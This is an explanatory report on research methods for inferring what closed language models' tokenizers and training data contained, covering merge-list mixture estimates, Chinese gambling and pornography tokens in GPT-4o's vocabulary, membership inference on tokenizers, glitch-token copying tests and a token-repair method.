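minimise Σₜ v⁽ᵗ⁾ + Σₚ vₚ, subject to v⁽ᵗ⁾ + vₚ + Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p, t).

This is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software can solve exactly. The full problem would be far too large, so the researchers use at most the first 30,000 merges. They solve the problem with a few constraints, add any others that the solution violates, and repeat until it violates none. Solving it for a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

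To measure accuracy, the researchers trained 100 tokenizers for each setting on randomly chosen data mixtures. The table converts the mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Mixture of | Categories | Random guess | Best simpler method | Merge list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural languages | 10 | 12 | 5.3 | 0.015 |
| Programming languages | 10 | 12 | 5.1 | 0.07 |
| English sources, such as books and web pages | 5 | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

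The simpler methods either measure how compactly the tokenizer encodes text from each category or assign each token to the category where it is most common. English sources are the hardest to separate because they share most of their vocabulary.

These errors apply when the samples come from the same collections as the tokenizer's data. An outsider studying a commercial tokenizer doesn't have such samples. When the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. That is still small enough to tell a mainly English corpus from a multilingual one, but too large to measure a language that makes up 1 per cent of the data.

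### The estimates for OpenAI's vocabularies

OpenAI has published the vocabularies of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-3.5. Hayase and colleagues estimated the composition of the data each tokenizer was trained on, as percentages of bytes.

| Category | GPT-2 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 83.6 | 27.3 | 20.7 |
| English books | 15.4 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
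| Code | 0.7 | 62.6 | 32.8 |
| Other languages | under 1 | 3.2 | 39.0 |

GPT-2 offers a partial check, because OpenAI filtered its training data to leave only English web pages, which agrees with the estimate of 99 per cent English. The estimate of 15 per cent books is more doubtful, since OpenAI did not deliberately include any. Hayase and colleagues point out that OpenAI did find some books in the collection, and they suggest there were more than OpenAI realised. But their method may overestimate books, since it is worst at telling English sources apart and gives books a share of at least 7 per cent for every tokenizer they studied.

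The changes in code and in other languages are much larger than the errors in the tests. Sixty-eight languages each made up at least 0.1 per cent of GPT-4o's corpus, led by French, Russian and Spanish at just under 3 per cent. Chinese made up only about 0.8 per cent.

### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

In May 2024, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Chinese speakers noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, credit Tianle Cai with the finding. Examples include "everyday lottery" and "Philippine Sunbet", the name of a gambling site. Later OpenAI models, including GPT-5, use the same vocabulary and often fail to repeat or explain such tokens.

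Whole Chinese phrases became tokens partly because Chinese is written without spaces between words. Tokenizers usually split text at spaces before running BPE, and merges can't cross the split. The English phrase "everyday lottery" therefore couldn't become one token, however often it appeared, but its Chinese equivalent can. This makes the vocabulary much better evidence of Chinese spam than of English spam, and the lack of long English spam tokens doesn't show that OpenAI's English text was cleaner.

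Zhang and colleagues set out to count these tokens. Six experts with doctorates, in fields including Chinese linguistics and sociology, agreed on the categories, and six undergraduates joined them to label the tokens. They looked up each token on Google because some are obscure. "Green grass", for example, turned out to be the name of a pornographic app. Among tokens of more than two Chinese characters, they labelled 773 as polluted:

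- 459 for online gambling
- 219 for adult content
- 47 for online video, such as "watch online"
- 34 for odd or meaningless phrases
- 14 for unofficial online games

The paper gives conflicting figures for how common these tokens are. According to the abstract, more than 23 per cent of the long Chinese tokens concern pornography or gambling. In the main table, those two categories make up 13.2 and 27.7 per cent, or 40.9 per cent together, and all five make up 46.6 per cent. The abstract's figure probably comes from the 3,920 tokens the team used to train a detector. That set includes tokens with only two characters, and 912 of its tokens (23.3 per cent) fall into one of the five categories. The paper also puts the number of long tokens at more than 3,500, whereas the percentages in the table imply about 1,660. The count of 773 is the safest figure.

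The detector is a version of the Chinese model GLM-4-32B trained on the experts' labels. It receives each token along with the top ten Google results for it. Zhang and colleagues used it on eight other vocabularies.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6 per cent |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68 per cent |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00 per cent |
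| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17 per cent |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77 per cent |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77 per cent |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08 per cent |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 per cent |

Many of the tokens the detector found are harmless. DeepSeek's 17 include "play game", "sex life" and the first four of the five characters in Aristotle's Chinese name. Qwen's 48 include the name of a large legal video service and a truncated name of the city of Hohhot. The truncated names are ordinary intermediate fragments. The low counts for both vocabularies are, if anything, too high, which strengthens the contrast with GPT-4o.

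The zero for GPT-4 may reflect a lack of Chinese text in its tokenizer corpus. Llama 3's vocabulary contains nearly all of GPT-4's and has only about 104 long Chinese tokens in total, so GPT-4's can have few. The estimate from the merge list puts Chinese at 0.0 per cent of GPT-4's tokenizer corpus. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the zero may indicate clean data, but a corpus with almost no Chinese would produce no Chinese spam tokens even if nobody had cleaned it.

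By contrast, DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 10,000 long Chinese tokens, six times as many as GPT-4o's, and hardly any spam. OpenAI most likely built GPT-4o's vocabulary from a fairly small amount of poorly filtered Chinese web text. Web crawls easily pick up this kind of spam. On one news page in mC4, a public multilingual collection, Zhang and colleagues found the name of a lottery game 67 times, all at the top and bottom of otherwise normal text.

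### Estimating a phrase's frequency from its ID

Because token IDs follow the merge order, Zhang and colleagues can use them to estimate frequency. They train a tokenizer on a public corpus, count how often each token occurs there and fit the formula

F = e^β₁ · i^β₂,

where F is the frequency of the token with ID i. Taking logarithms gives log F = β₁ + β₂ log i, which is a straight line.

Real tokens are scattered widely around any such line, so the researchers fit three lines by quantile regression. If u is the vertical distance of a point from the line, positive above it and negative below, the method minimises the sum of

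ρ_τ(u) = τu for u ≥ 0, and (τ − 1)u for u < 0.

With τ = 0.5, points above and below the line count equally, which gives a median line. With τ = 0.999, a point above the line is penalised 999 times as much as one the same distance below, so about 99.9 per cent of the points end up below the line. With τ = 0.01, only about 1 per cent do, which gives a lower limit.

The paper also derives limits from BPE itself. A string can't be more frequent than any of its parts, or less frequent than any longer string that contains it:

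max F(longer strings containing t) ≤ F(t) ≤ min F(parts of t).

This holds if F counts strings, as in the paper's example, but intermediate fragments make it false if F counts the tokens that the finished tokenizer produces.

The researchers can estimate frequencies in a secret corpus only if lines fitted to one corpus also work for another. They tested this on four public corpora (the Pile, C4, Dolma and ROOTS), after adding the same Chinese pages to each to make up 10 per cent of the mixture. When they used lines fitted to each of the other three corpora to estimate frequencies in Dolma, only 60 to 69 per cent of the frequencies fell between the upper and lower lines. For every other pair, including those where Dolma supplied the lines, at least 96 per cent did, and usually more than 99 per cent.

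These percentages make the method look more precise than it is. The lines are meant to enclose almost every token, so a frequency can fall between them and still be far from the median estimate. The Chinese pages were also the same in all four mixtures, whereas OpenAI's would be different. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result for Dolma to its wider scatter, which they measure as the difference in slope between the upper and lower lines. But Dolma scores 0.68, and the Pile, for which the method worked well, scores 0.66. An outsider can't know whether OpenAI's corpus behaves more like the Pile or like Dolma.

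They also tested the median line on mC4. To estimate the share of Chinese text that is polluted, they add up frequency times length for the polluted tokens and divide by the same sum for all Chinese tokens:

R = Σ F(t)S(t) over polluted tokens / Σ F(t)S(t) over Chinese tokens,

where S(t) is the token's size in bytes. This gives 3.13 per cent, and the true figure is 2.14 per cent. An error of almost half is acceptable for judging the scale of the problem. The estimates for the separate categories were less accurate.

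### The estimate for one performer

The five-character name of a Japanese adult-film performer has the ID 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Using the formula, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the name made up 0.000085 per cent of the training text. They divide this by the name's share of the text on web pages that mention her, and conclude that such pages made up about 0.5 per cent of the training text.

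As a check, they mixed pages about her into the Pile at 0.5 per cent and trained a new tokenizer. It assigned the name an ID of 181,497, within 2.4 per cent of the real one, while higher or lower shares gave clearly different IDs. The three fragments of her name in GPT-4o's vocabulary also received similar IDs, but these add little evidence because they are only intermediate fragments.

The paper is unclear about what the 0.5 per cent is a share of. Its summary of findings refers to GPT-4o's Chinese training data, and the formula divides by Chinese tokens only. But the experiment mixed the pages into the full Pile, which is mostly English, and a later passage refers to GPT-4o's training dataset as a whole.

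Neither reading fits well with the estimate that about 0.8 per cent of the tokenizer corpus was Chinese. If pages about the performer made up 0.5 per cent of all the data, they would be more than 60 per cent of the Chinese text. Even if the Chinese share were 3 per cent, they would be a sixth of the Chinese text. If they instead made up 0.5 per cent of the Chinese text, they would be 0.004 per cent of all the data, and the experiment used a share 125 times as large.

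The experiment can't establish how many pages are about her because it doesn't test how often those pages mention her. The name's ID depends on how often the name occurs, which is the share of pages about her multiplied by the density of the name on them. Dividing 0.000085 by 0.5 gives a density of 0.017 per cent, or one mention in about 29,000 Chinese characters if Zhang and colleagues measured both shares in bytes. Spam pages could easily repeat a name ten times as often, in which case a tenth as many pages would have produced the same ID. The match is still fair evidence for the frequency of the name in a corpus like the Pile.

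The paper also reports that the name occurs about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello" (ID 188,633). But the two IDs are only 1.4 per cent apart, so any plausible line gives the two tokens nearly equal frequencies. The 2.6 probably comes from multiplying frequency by length. The name takes 15 bytes and the greeting 6, a ratio of 2.5, which a slope between −1 and −3 would raise to between 2.54 and 2.61. If so, the name takes up about 2.6 times as much text as the greeting but occurs about equally often, which is still remarkable.

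### Testing whether a tokenizer corpus included a website

The performer's name is evidence about a kind of page, but disputes over copyright or privacy usually concern a particular source. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt to identify such sources from a vocabulary. The researchers took 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites in C4, trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites, and tried to work out which sites were in that half.

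Their best method trains 96 more tokenizers, called shadow tokenizers, on other random selections of sites. For each site, it finds the tokens that appear only in shadow vocabularies trained with that site, or only in those trained without it. It then checks which group the target vocabulary resembles more. Another method takes less compute and needs only one shadow tokenizer. It tests for a token that is rare overall, as estimated from its place in the merge order, but occurs mostly on the site.

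Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens carry this evidence. They treat the vocabulary as having a threshold θ, so that a string t becomes a token if

f_rest(t) + f_site(t) ≥ θ,

where the two terms count its occurrences in the rest of the corpus and on the site. Suppose θ is 500 and a site uses a phrase 200 times. If the phrase occurs 10,000 times elsewhere, it becomes a token with or without the site. If it occurs 100 times elsewhere, it never does. Only if it occurs between 300 and 499 times elsewhere does its presence in the vocabulary depend on the site. Real BPE is more complicated, since tokens compete for places and are built from one another.

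Jain and colleagues therefore measure how much of a site's text the target tokenizer encodes with tokens that few shadow vocabularies contain. They compare the result with the same measure for shadow tokenizers trained without the site. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen included site above a randomly chosen excluded one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the share of included sites each method identifies when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the excluded ones.

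| Method | Shadow tokenizers | AUC, 80,000 tokens | AUC, 200,000 tokens | Included sites identified, 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of merge order | 96 | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.9 per cent |
| Frequency estimate | 1 | 0.610 | 0.740 | 27.9 per cent |
| Overlap of distinctive tokens | 96 | 0.693 | 0.771 | 34.6 per cent |
| Rare-token share (Jain and colleagues) | up to 20 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 36.8 per cent |

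Merge order works well for estimating mixtures but is useless for detecting a single website, which is too small to change the order of common pairs. A website can, however, push a few rare strings over the threshold for entering the vocabulary. Larger vocabularies contain more of these strings, and larger sites supply more of them. For sites with 800 to 1,200 pages, the overlap method reached an AUC of 0.882 with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

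The experiments were much easier than a real case would be. On average, each included site made up about 0.05 per cent of the tokenizer's data, and few websites would make up that much of a commercial developer's corpus. The researchers also knew the training procedure and could draw shadow data from the same collection. Tong and colleagues compared commercial tokenizers only with one another. The two most similar vocabularies, DeepSeek-R1's and Llama 3's, had a Jaccard index of 0.385, meaning that 38.5 per cent of the tokens found in either were in both. This shows that commercial vocabularies contain distinctive tokens, but it doesn't show that anyone can trace those tokens to the right websites.

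Half of the candidate sites in the experiments were in the training data. At that share, and with the last column's settings, about 97 per cent of the sites that the rare-token method flags would be in the data. If only one candidate in a hundred were in the data, the figure would drop to about 27 per cent. Courts and journalists would need to know which share is closer to their own case.

A developer can weaken these tests by deleting rare tokens from the vocabulary. When Tong and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 64 times, the AUC of the overlap method fell from 0.771 to 0.717, and the tokenizer encoded text slightly less compactly. Jain and colleagues still reached an AUC of 0.768 with weights chosen for the altered vocabulary. At 80,000 tokens, their AUC was 0.750 before the deletion and 0.822 after, but these figures aren't comparable because they used fixed weights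 for the unaltered vocabularies and retuned them for the altered ones.

### Publishing a vocabulary without its order

A company could also withhold the merge list. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, tested whether a model still works if its tokenizer has only the vocabulary. They encoded prompts for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which was trained on text encoded with merges, in two ways that use only the vocabulary. One repeatedly takes the longest token that matches the start of the remaining text, and the other splits each word into the fewest possible tokens.

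The first way worked surprisingly well. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 65.6 to 70.5 per cent. Translation from German was nearly as good as before, but translation from Czech became clearly worse, falling from 0.685 to 0.633 on an automatic quality score. Applying the merges in random order did much more damage to open-ended writing. The results come from one model, so they show that a merge list can be unnecessary, but not that every model can do without one.

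Withholding the merge list wouldn't hide much if the published vocabulary kept its order, because anyone can rebuild the merges from a list of tokens in the order BPE created them, as Hayase and colleagues point out. A company would also have to shuffle the token IDs, which would block the mixture estimate and the estimate of frequency from IDs. Readers could still recognise gambling slogans. The evidence that Jain and colleagues use would also remain, because it depends on which tokens exist and not on their order. In their tests, choosing merges partly at random still left an AUC of about 0.71.

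Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that hiding the list would also make models harder to audit from outside.

### Whether the tokenizer corpus resembles the training corpus

All these methods describe the text used to build the vocabulary. Tong and colleagues assume that this text represents the model's training data, and list Meta's first LLaMA model among their examples. But the mixture estimated from LLaMA's merges differs greatly from the training mixture that Meta reported.

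| Source | Reported for training, per cent | Estimated for the tokenizer, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82.0 | 11.3 (English only) |
| Books | 4.5 | 23.1 |
| Code | 4.5 | 19.2 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5 | 6.7 (English only) |
| Scientific papers | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Other languages | not listed separately | 31.7 |

Even if all the text in other languages came from the web, web pages would make up only 43 per cent of the tokenizer corpus. LLaMA's tokenizer builds its merges from characters instead of bytes, which makes the method less accurate, but in tests the typical error was below 1 percentage point. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture with more books. Their method also has difficulty telling English sources apart, which may explain some of the difference.

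Meta reported that a little over 5 per cent of Llama 3's training data was high-quality text in languages other than English. But the merges Meta added to GPT-3.5's list imply a tokenizer corpus with 48.5 per cent of its text in those languages. Meta evidently chose this text to improve the vocabulary for those languages, not to match the training data. OpenAI may have done the same for GPT-4o, so the 39 per cent of other languages in its tokenizer corpus could be well above their share in training. Similarly, the 63 per cent of code in the corpus behind GPT-4's vocabulary may not reflect the share of code in its training data.

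A vocabulary also becomes outdated when a company reuses it. OpenAI had completed GPT-4o's vocabulary by May 2024, so it contains no information about text that the company collected later to train GPT-5.

Some evidence suggests that the tokenizer corpus and the training corpus contained different shares of Chinese spam. Zhang and colleagues describe their 0.5 per cent as a share of GPT-4o's training data. By their estimate, the performer's name would then occur about 17,000 times in every 300 gigabytes of Chinese text. A token that common should have a well-trained embedding, yet GPT-4o handles tokens of this kind badly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the spam was present in the first stage of training but not in the later stages, which trained the model to answer users. This is possible, but many ordinary rare words would also be missing from the later stages, and models can usually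 repeat them. A simpler explanation is that the training corpus contained much less of the spam than the tokenizer corpus did. In that case, 0.5 per cent would overstate the share in the training data, even if it were correct for the tokenizer corpus.

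## Testing closed models with prompts

The spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary were common in its tokenizer corpus. To find out whether their tokens were rare in training, an outsider has to test the model, which for most closed models can only be done by sending prompts. Researchers usually ask the model to copy a string exactly. This test is easy to run, but a failure can have many causes, so the test's value as evidence depends on how the researcher chose the strings and what they compared them with.

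### Copying a list of passwords

Land and Bartolo tested closed models with a prompt asking for help with some Python code. The code contained a list of strings called "passwords", several to a line, and the model had to put each one on its own line. They told the model to copy every string exactly, however strange, because the application would break otherwise. Each password contained a suspicious token. Some also started with a label such as "Llama2:", which recorded the token's origin. The label also kept a leading space from coming right after the quotation mark, where models often drop it. Other prompts worked too, but this one produced fewer false alarms.

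The researchers had to find candidates differently for each company.

| Closed models | Source of the candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral medium and large | Under-trained tokens in Llama 2 and in Mistral's open models | Medium failed on Llama 2's tokens, large on those of Mistral's open models |
| Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 | Long tokens contained in even longer ones, from the tokenizer Anthropic published for Claude 2 | Claude 2.1 failed on some, the Claude 3 models on none |
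| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Under-trained tokens in open models that share their vocabulary | Both failed on many |
| GPT-4o | Analysis of its published vocabulary | Failed on various tokens, including Chinese advertising phrases |

The Mistral results are stronger evidence of the models' origins than of their training data. A leaked early version of Mistral medium had already suggested that the company built the model from Llama 2 70B, and the failures on Llama 2's tokens support this. Mistral large sometimes answered with control tokens, including a marker for calling tools. These turned out to be in the vocabulary of another Mistral model, 8x22B, so a copying test can occasionally expose part of a vocabulary that the company has not documented.

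For Claude 2.1, Land and Bartolo looked for probable intermediate fragments, such as "CandidateFaciNum", part of the longer token "iCandidateFaciNum". Such fragments are rare in almost any training text, so Claude 2.1's failures on them are not evidence that Anthropic left anything out of its training data. The Claude 3 models' success with the same strings is also uninformative. Anthropic warns in its code that the Claude 2 tokenizer is not accurate for Claude 3, so the newer models' tokenizer probably splits these strings into several ordinary tokens.

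OpenAI's older models often replaced a string with a wrong one and then failed to distinguish the two, or repeated themselves until the output broke down. One rare Chinese character seems to make GPT-4o produce its end-of-text token, which ends the response. Land and Bartolo call this part of their work a brief exploration and give examples rather than failure rates.

Shared errors can also link an instruction-tuned model to its base model. A 2023 post, *anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of instruct*, reports that two OpenAI models asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" began almost every answer with "dis" or "dist". Their common base model gave each of these about a one-in-three chance, while the other base models gave them less than 0.1 per cent. The method found no match for two other models. *UTF*, by Cai, Yu and colleagues, uses the same idea to fingerprint models deliberately,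 by training them to answer under-trained tokens with chosen text.

### Every token in GPT-4's vocabulary

A copying test is more informative if it covers the whole vocabulary, because it then also shows how often ordinary tokens fail. In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) ran such a test on GPT-4 for $24.39. Waligóra prompted the model to repeat the user's message exactly, and each message was a single token from the cl100k vocabulary. The API returned one token, along with the probabilities of the five most likely choices.

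GPT-4 was nearly always confident, giving its top choice an average probability of 97.85 per cent. Waligóra flagged a token if the entropy of the top five predictions was above 1.0, if more than 10 per cent of the probability fell outside the top five, or if the top choice led the next by less than 50 percentage points. These rules flagged 1,621 tokens. Waligóra then tested each one ten more times at temperature 1, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. Only 478 produced at least one wrong answer, and 413 of those did so in most attempts.

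About 70 per cent of the flagged tokens were false alarms. In many cases the model merely had no clear preference between variants, such as "project" with a tab or a space in front. The 478 confirmed tokens are about 0.5 per cent of the vocabulary, within the range Land and Bartolo found for open models.

The initial screening detects low confidence, but a model can also be confidently wrong. The OpenAI model that turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute" gave the first token of its answer a probability of 99.8 per cent. Waligóra's rules would miss any such errors by GPT-4, so 478 is best read as a minimum.

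GPT-4 returned no probabilities for a few tokens, including "JSGlobalScope". Waligóra found this surprising, since a language model always predicts something. GPT-4 may have immediately predicted the end of the text, as GPT-4o seems to do with the Chinese character.

Waligóra also showed that these tokens can cause errors in a realistic task. When asked what a short C program would print, GPT-4 gave the right answer, 42, but called the function "atrigesimal" by five different names, including "webElementX" and "richTextPanel". Adding a space before "atrigesimal" makes the tokenizer split it into three tokens, and the error disappears.

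Several of the failing strings, such as " colorWithRed" and ".DataGridViewTriState", are names from Apple's and Microsoft's programming libraries. Waligóra suggests that OpenAI removed some data after building the tokenizer, but had no way to check this. The examples are consistent with code making up a smaller share of GPT-4's training data than of the code-heavy corpus used to build its tokenizer.

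### Chinese spam tokens in ten OpenAI models

Zhang and colleagues compared the Chinese spam tokens they had labelled in GPT-4o's vocabulary with normal Chinese tokens. They asked ten OpenAI models to explain each token and to repeat it. They counted a repetition as correct only if it matched the token exactly, and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to grade the explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

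| Model | Explains normal tokens | Explains spam tokens | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats spam tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8 | 31.2 | 91.0 | 35.4 |
| o1-mini | 85.6 | 28.9 | 94.3 | 46.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
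| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6 | 34.5 | 94.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 86.3 | 33.7 | 92.9 | 46.0 |

GPT-4-turbo serves as the control. It uses the older cl100k vocabulary, which has none of these tokens, so it reads the same phrases as sequences of shorter and more common tokens. To estimate how much of GPT-4o's difficulty comes from the tokens themselves, subtract the control's drop from GPT-4o's:

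effect of the tokens = (normal − spam) for GPT-4o − (normal − spam) for GPT-4-turbo.

The difference is 41.8 − 0 = 41.8 percentage points for repetition and 44.3 − 13.9 = 30.4 points for explanation. GPT-4-turbo probably loses most of its 13.9 points because the names of gambling sites are obscure however a tokenizer splits them.

The subtraction assumes that the phrases would be equally hard for both models if they had the same tokenizer, which is doubtful for explanations. If OpenAI removed more spam from GPT-4o's training data than from GPT-4-turbo's, GPT-4o would explain these sites' names less accurately even if its tokenizer split them into ordinary tokens. Copying a phrase doesn't require knowing what it means, so the 41.8-point difference in copying is better evidence of a fault in the tokens.

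GPT-4o still repeats 54.2 per cent of the spam tokens correctly, or about 419 if the researchers tested all 773. The spam label describes what a phrase means or where it usually appears, and some spam phrases, such as "watch online" and "free video", are also common on ordinary websites. A spam phrase in the vocabulary does not by itself show that its token was rare in training, so each token needs its own test.

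GPT-4o-mini does much worse than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1-mini does worse than GPT-4.1. Model size can affect copying, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the models' training data differed, so the failure rates can't be used to measure how much spam each model was trained on.

Wrong answers are also evidence of what was in the training corpus. Zhang and colleagues found that a model given one spam token tends to respond with other, related ones. Training makes tokens that are absent from the corpus improbable, so if a model responds to the name of one gambling site with the name of another, the second name was probably in the corpus, though the name in the prompt may not have been.

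### Designing a sound test

None of these studies uses every control that an outsider would want. A researcher who suspects that a closed model had little training on the token "atrigesimal" should encode the entire prompt with the published tokenizer before testing the model, and check that the token's ID appears in the result. Small changes in punctuation or spacing can change the tokens. Many cl100k tokens start with a tab or a symbol, such as "$PostalCodesNL", and a space before the string makes the tokenizer split it differently.

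The comparison tokens should resemble the suspicious one in length, script and kind of text. They should also have nearby IDs, which roughly indicate similar frequency in the tokenizer corpus. If the model copies these tokens reliably but fails on "atrigesimal", the difference is more likely to come from training than from the difficulty of the task.

The researcher should then give the model the same string in a form that the tokenizer splits up. For an English string, adding or removing a leading space is often enough. In Chinese, a space between two characters prevents the tokenizer from joining them. The following table shows how to read the combined results.

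| Suspicious token | Same string, split | Comparison tokens | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Pass | The token is under-trained |
| Fails | Fails | Pass | The string itself causes trouble, or its pieces are faulty too |
| Fails | Passes | Often fail | The model copies many long tokens badly, or the scoring is too strict |
| Passes | Passes | Pass | The token had enough training, or the company has repaired it |

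If splitting a suspected glitch token into shorter tokens doesn't fix the model's output, that is only weak evidence that the token isn't at fault. Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens in three open models with the two tokens from which BPE had built them. This fixed only 38 to 44 per cent of the glitch tokens, while choosing the best replacement sequence for each one fixed 85 to 89 per cent. A researcher should therefore try several splits before concluding that the problem is the string itself rather than the token.

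Testing a model with a different tokenizer provides another check. GPT-4-turbo's perfect repetition scores show that the Chinese phrases are not inherently hard to copy. But models also differ in ability and content rules, so this check can't replace a comparison within the same model.

Repeated samples are necessary because even ordinary tokens sometimes fail. Suppose a model miscopies an ordinary token in 10 per cent of attempts. Testing 100,000 such tokens once would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that a token fails at least six times out of ten is

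Σ C(10, k) 0.1ᵏ 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 10, ≈ 0.00015,

which leaves about 15 false alarms. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. At temperature 0 the answers would be nearly identical, so repetition would add little, and a consistent habit would produce the same error at any temperature. The researcher therefore needs several wordings as well as several samples.

The way responses to a simple prompt are scored can also mislead. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes a test prompt that contains the token in quotation marks and an instruction to repeat it and write nothing else. DeepSeek's models responded to " Nameeee" as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression. An exact-match rule would score that clear error the same as a response that dropped only the leading space.

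### Which vocabulary the model uses

All of these controls require the outsider to know how the model's tokenizer splits a string. OpenAI makes this easiest, because its free library *tiktoken* contains its tokenizers and looks up the right one from a model's name. Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py*, a hosted copy of the file that does this lookup, assigns o200k_base to GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and cl100k_base to names that begin with "gpt-4-", such as GPT-4-turbo. Docs.rs' *tiktoken rs*, the documentation for an unofficial version of the library in another programming language, lists o200k_base for GPT-5.

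OpenAI's library is still in active use, and Shantanu Jain's *tiktoken 0.14.0* (2026) came out on 17 August. Anyone testing a newer model such as GPT-6 should look up that model in the current release before assuming it shares GPT-5's vocabulary.

Anthropic's Claude 2 tokenizer is a poor starting point for testing current Claude models because it was already inaccurate for Claude 3. Google publishes the vocabulary of its open Gemma models along with their weights, and a researcher can use it to choose candidate tokens for testing Gemini, Google's closed model family. But if Gemini repeats a candidate string correctly, the result is uninformative unless Gemini's tokenizer encodes that string as the same single token.

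If a company doesn't publish its model's vocabulary, token counts are a limited substitute. Companies that charge by the token report how many tokens a request used, and some let customers count the tokens in a prompt before sending it. A researcher can replace a word known to be one token with the suspicious string and compare the counts for the two prompts. If the count stays the same, the string is probably also a single token. Any hidden instructions add the same number of tokens to both counts, so they don't affect the comparison.

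The same method can test whether a model uses a known tokenizer. A few matching counts prove little, because many tokenizers encode common words in the same way. Matching counts on hundreds of unusual strings would be strong evidence, and one clear mismatch would show a difference in either the tokenizer or the way the company prepares the text. But a count doesn't reveal a token's ID or its place in the merge order. Searching for unknown glitch tokens this way would also be slow, because the researcher has to think of each string before counting its tokens.

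### Cleaning, refusals and repair

Even if the user has the right tokenizer, the model may not receive what they typed. A company can trim spaces, remove control characters or block text that imitates its special tokens. If it trims a leading space, the model may read a different token from the one under test. Token counts can reveal some of these changes, but not a substitution that leaves the total the same.

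A model may also refuse to write a string that it processes correctly, particularly if the string is a pornographic phrase or looks like a password. A researcher who reads the answers can easily recognise outright refusals, but an automatic scorer that looks only for an exact match would count them as glitches. It would also count translations as glitches if the model habitually translates foreign words into English. If the model translates the split string too, the token is not the cause.

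Repair creates the opposite problem by making an under-trained token look well trained. Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch, published in October 2026, works between the tokenizer and the model without changing either. It keeps a table of known glitch tokens. When one appears in the input, GlitchPatch replaces its ID with the IDs of other tokens that spell exactly the same text, so the original ID never reaches the model.

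The developer builds the table in advance. For each glitch token, the method looks for sequences of normal tokens that cover the same bytes, ranks them with a quick estimate, and tests up to eight on the model. Twelve prompts produce a score for each sequence:

U = (prompts fixed) / 12 − 2 × (prompts broken) / (prompts passed originally) − 0.02 × (tokens added) / 8.

The method keeps the sequence with the highest score above 0.05 if it also passes seven further prompts. Breaking a prompt lowers the score at least twice as much as fixing one raises it, so the method avoids replacements that fix one fault but cause another. If the original token fails all twelve prompts, the formula is undefined and the method leaves the token alone, so some of the worst glitch tokens may remain.

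On ten open-weight models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10 per cent of glitch tokens, which then passed tests of repetition, spelling and counting. Among tokens that had failed the repetition test, it fixed 82.24 per cent. The average share of the vocabulary that failed at least one test fell from 14.88 to 2.27 per cent, although the training had not changed. An outsider who tested a model before and after such a repair could easily conclude that the company had retrained it on better data.

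Tang and colleagues don't report that any company uses GlitchPatch, and other repairs are possible. The paper also tests three methods that change the model's internal values or weights, which fixed between 25 and 71 per cent of the same tokens. Because a closed model may have been repaired, successful copying no longer shows that a token had enough training. A failure is still informative if it passes the controls, because a repair wouldn't be expected to cause one.

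An outsider might sometimes detect a GlitchPatch repair. The replacement adds as many as eight tokens, so the reported token count would rise if the company counts after the substitution. The remaining failures could also be a sign of repair. In Qwen3.8-27B, the method fixed none of the glitch tokens that had no alternative spelling in the vocabulary, 85.4 per cent of those with one to three, and 98.7 per cent of those with more than fifty. A model that copies almost every long token but fails on many short ones may have been repaired, though ordinary training might produce the same pattern.

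### The Claude Opus 5 report

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post by Hruss (2026), reports that Claude Opus 5 responds to the words "see the below", followed by a dash on a new line, with text that looks like a message from a user. Hruss at first suspected that Claude was showing other people's prompts, but then concluded that it was treating the prompt as unfinished text and continuing it, as a base model would. Tang and colleagues cite the post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Opus 5, but it describes a different behavior.

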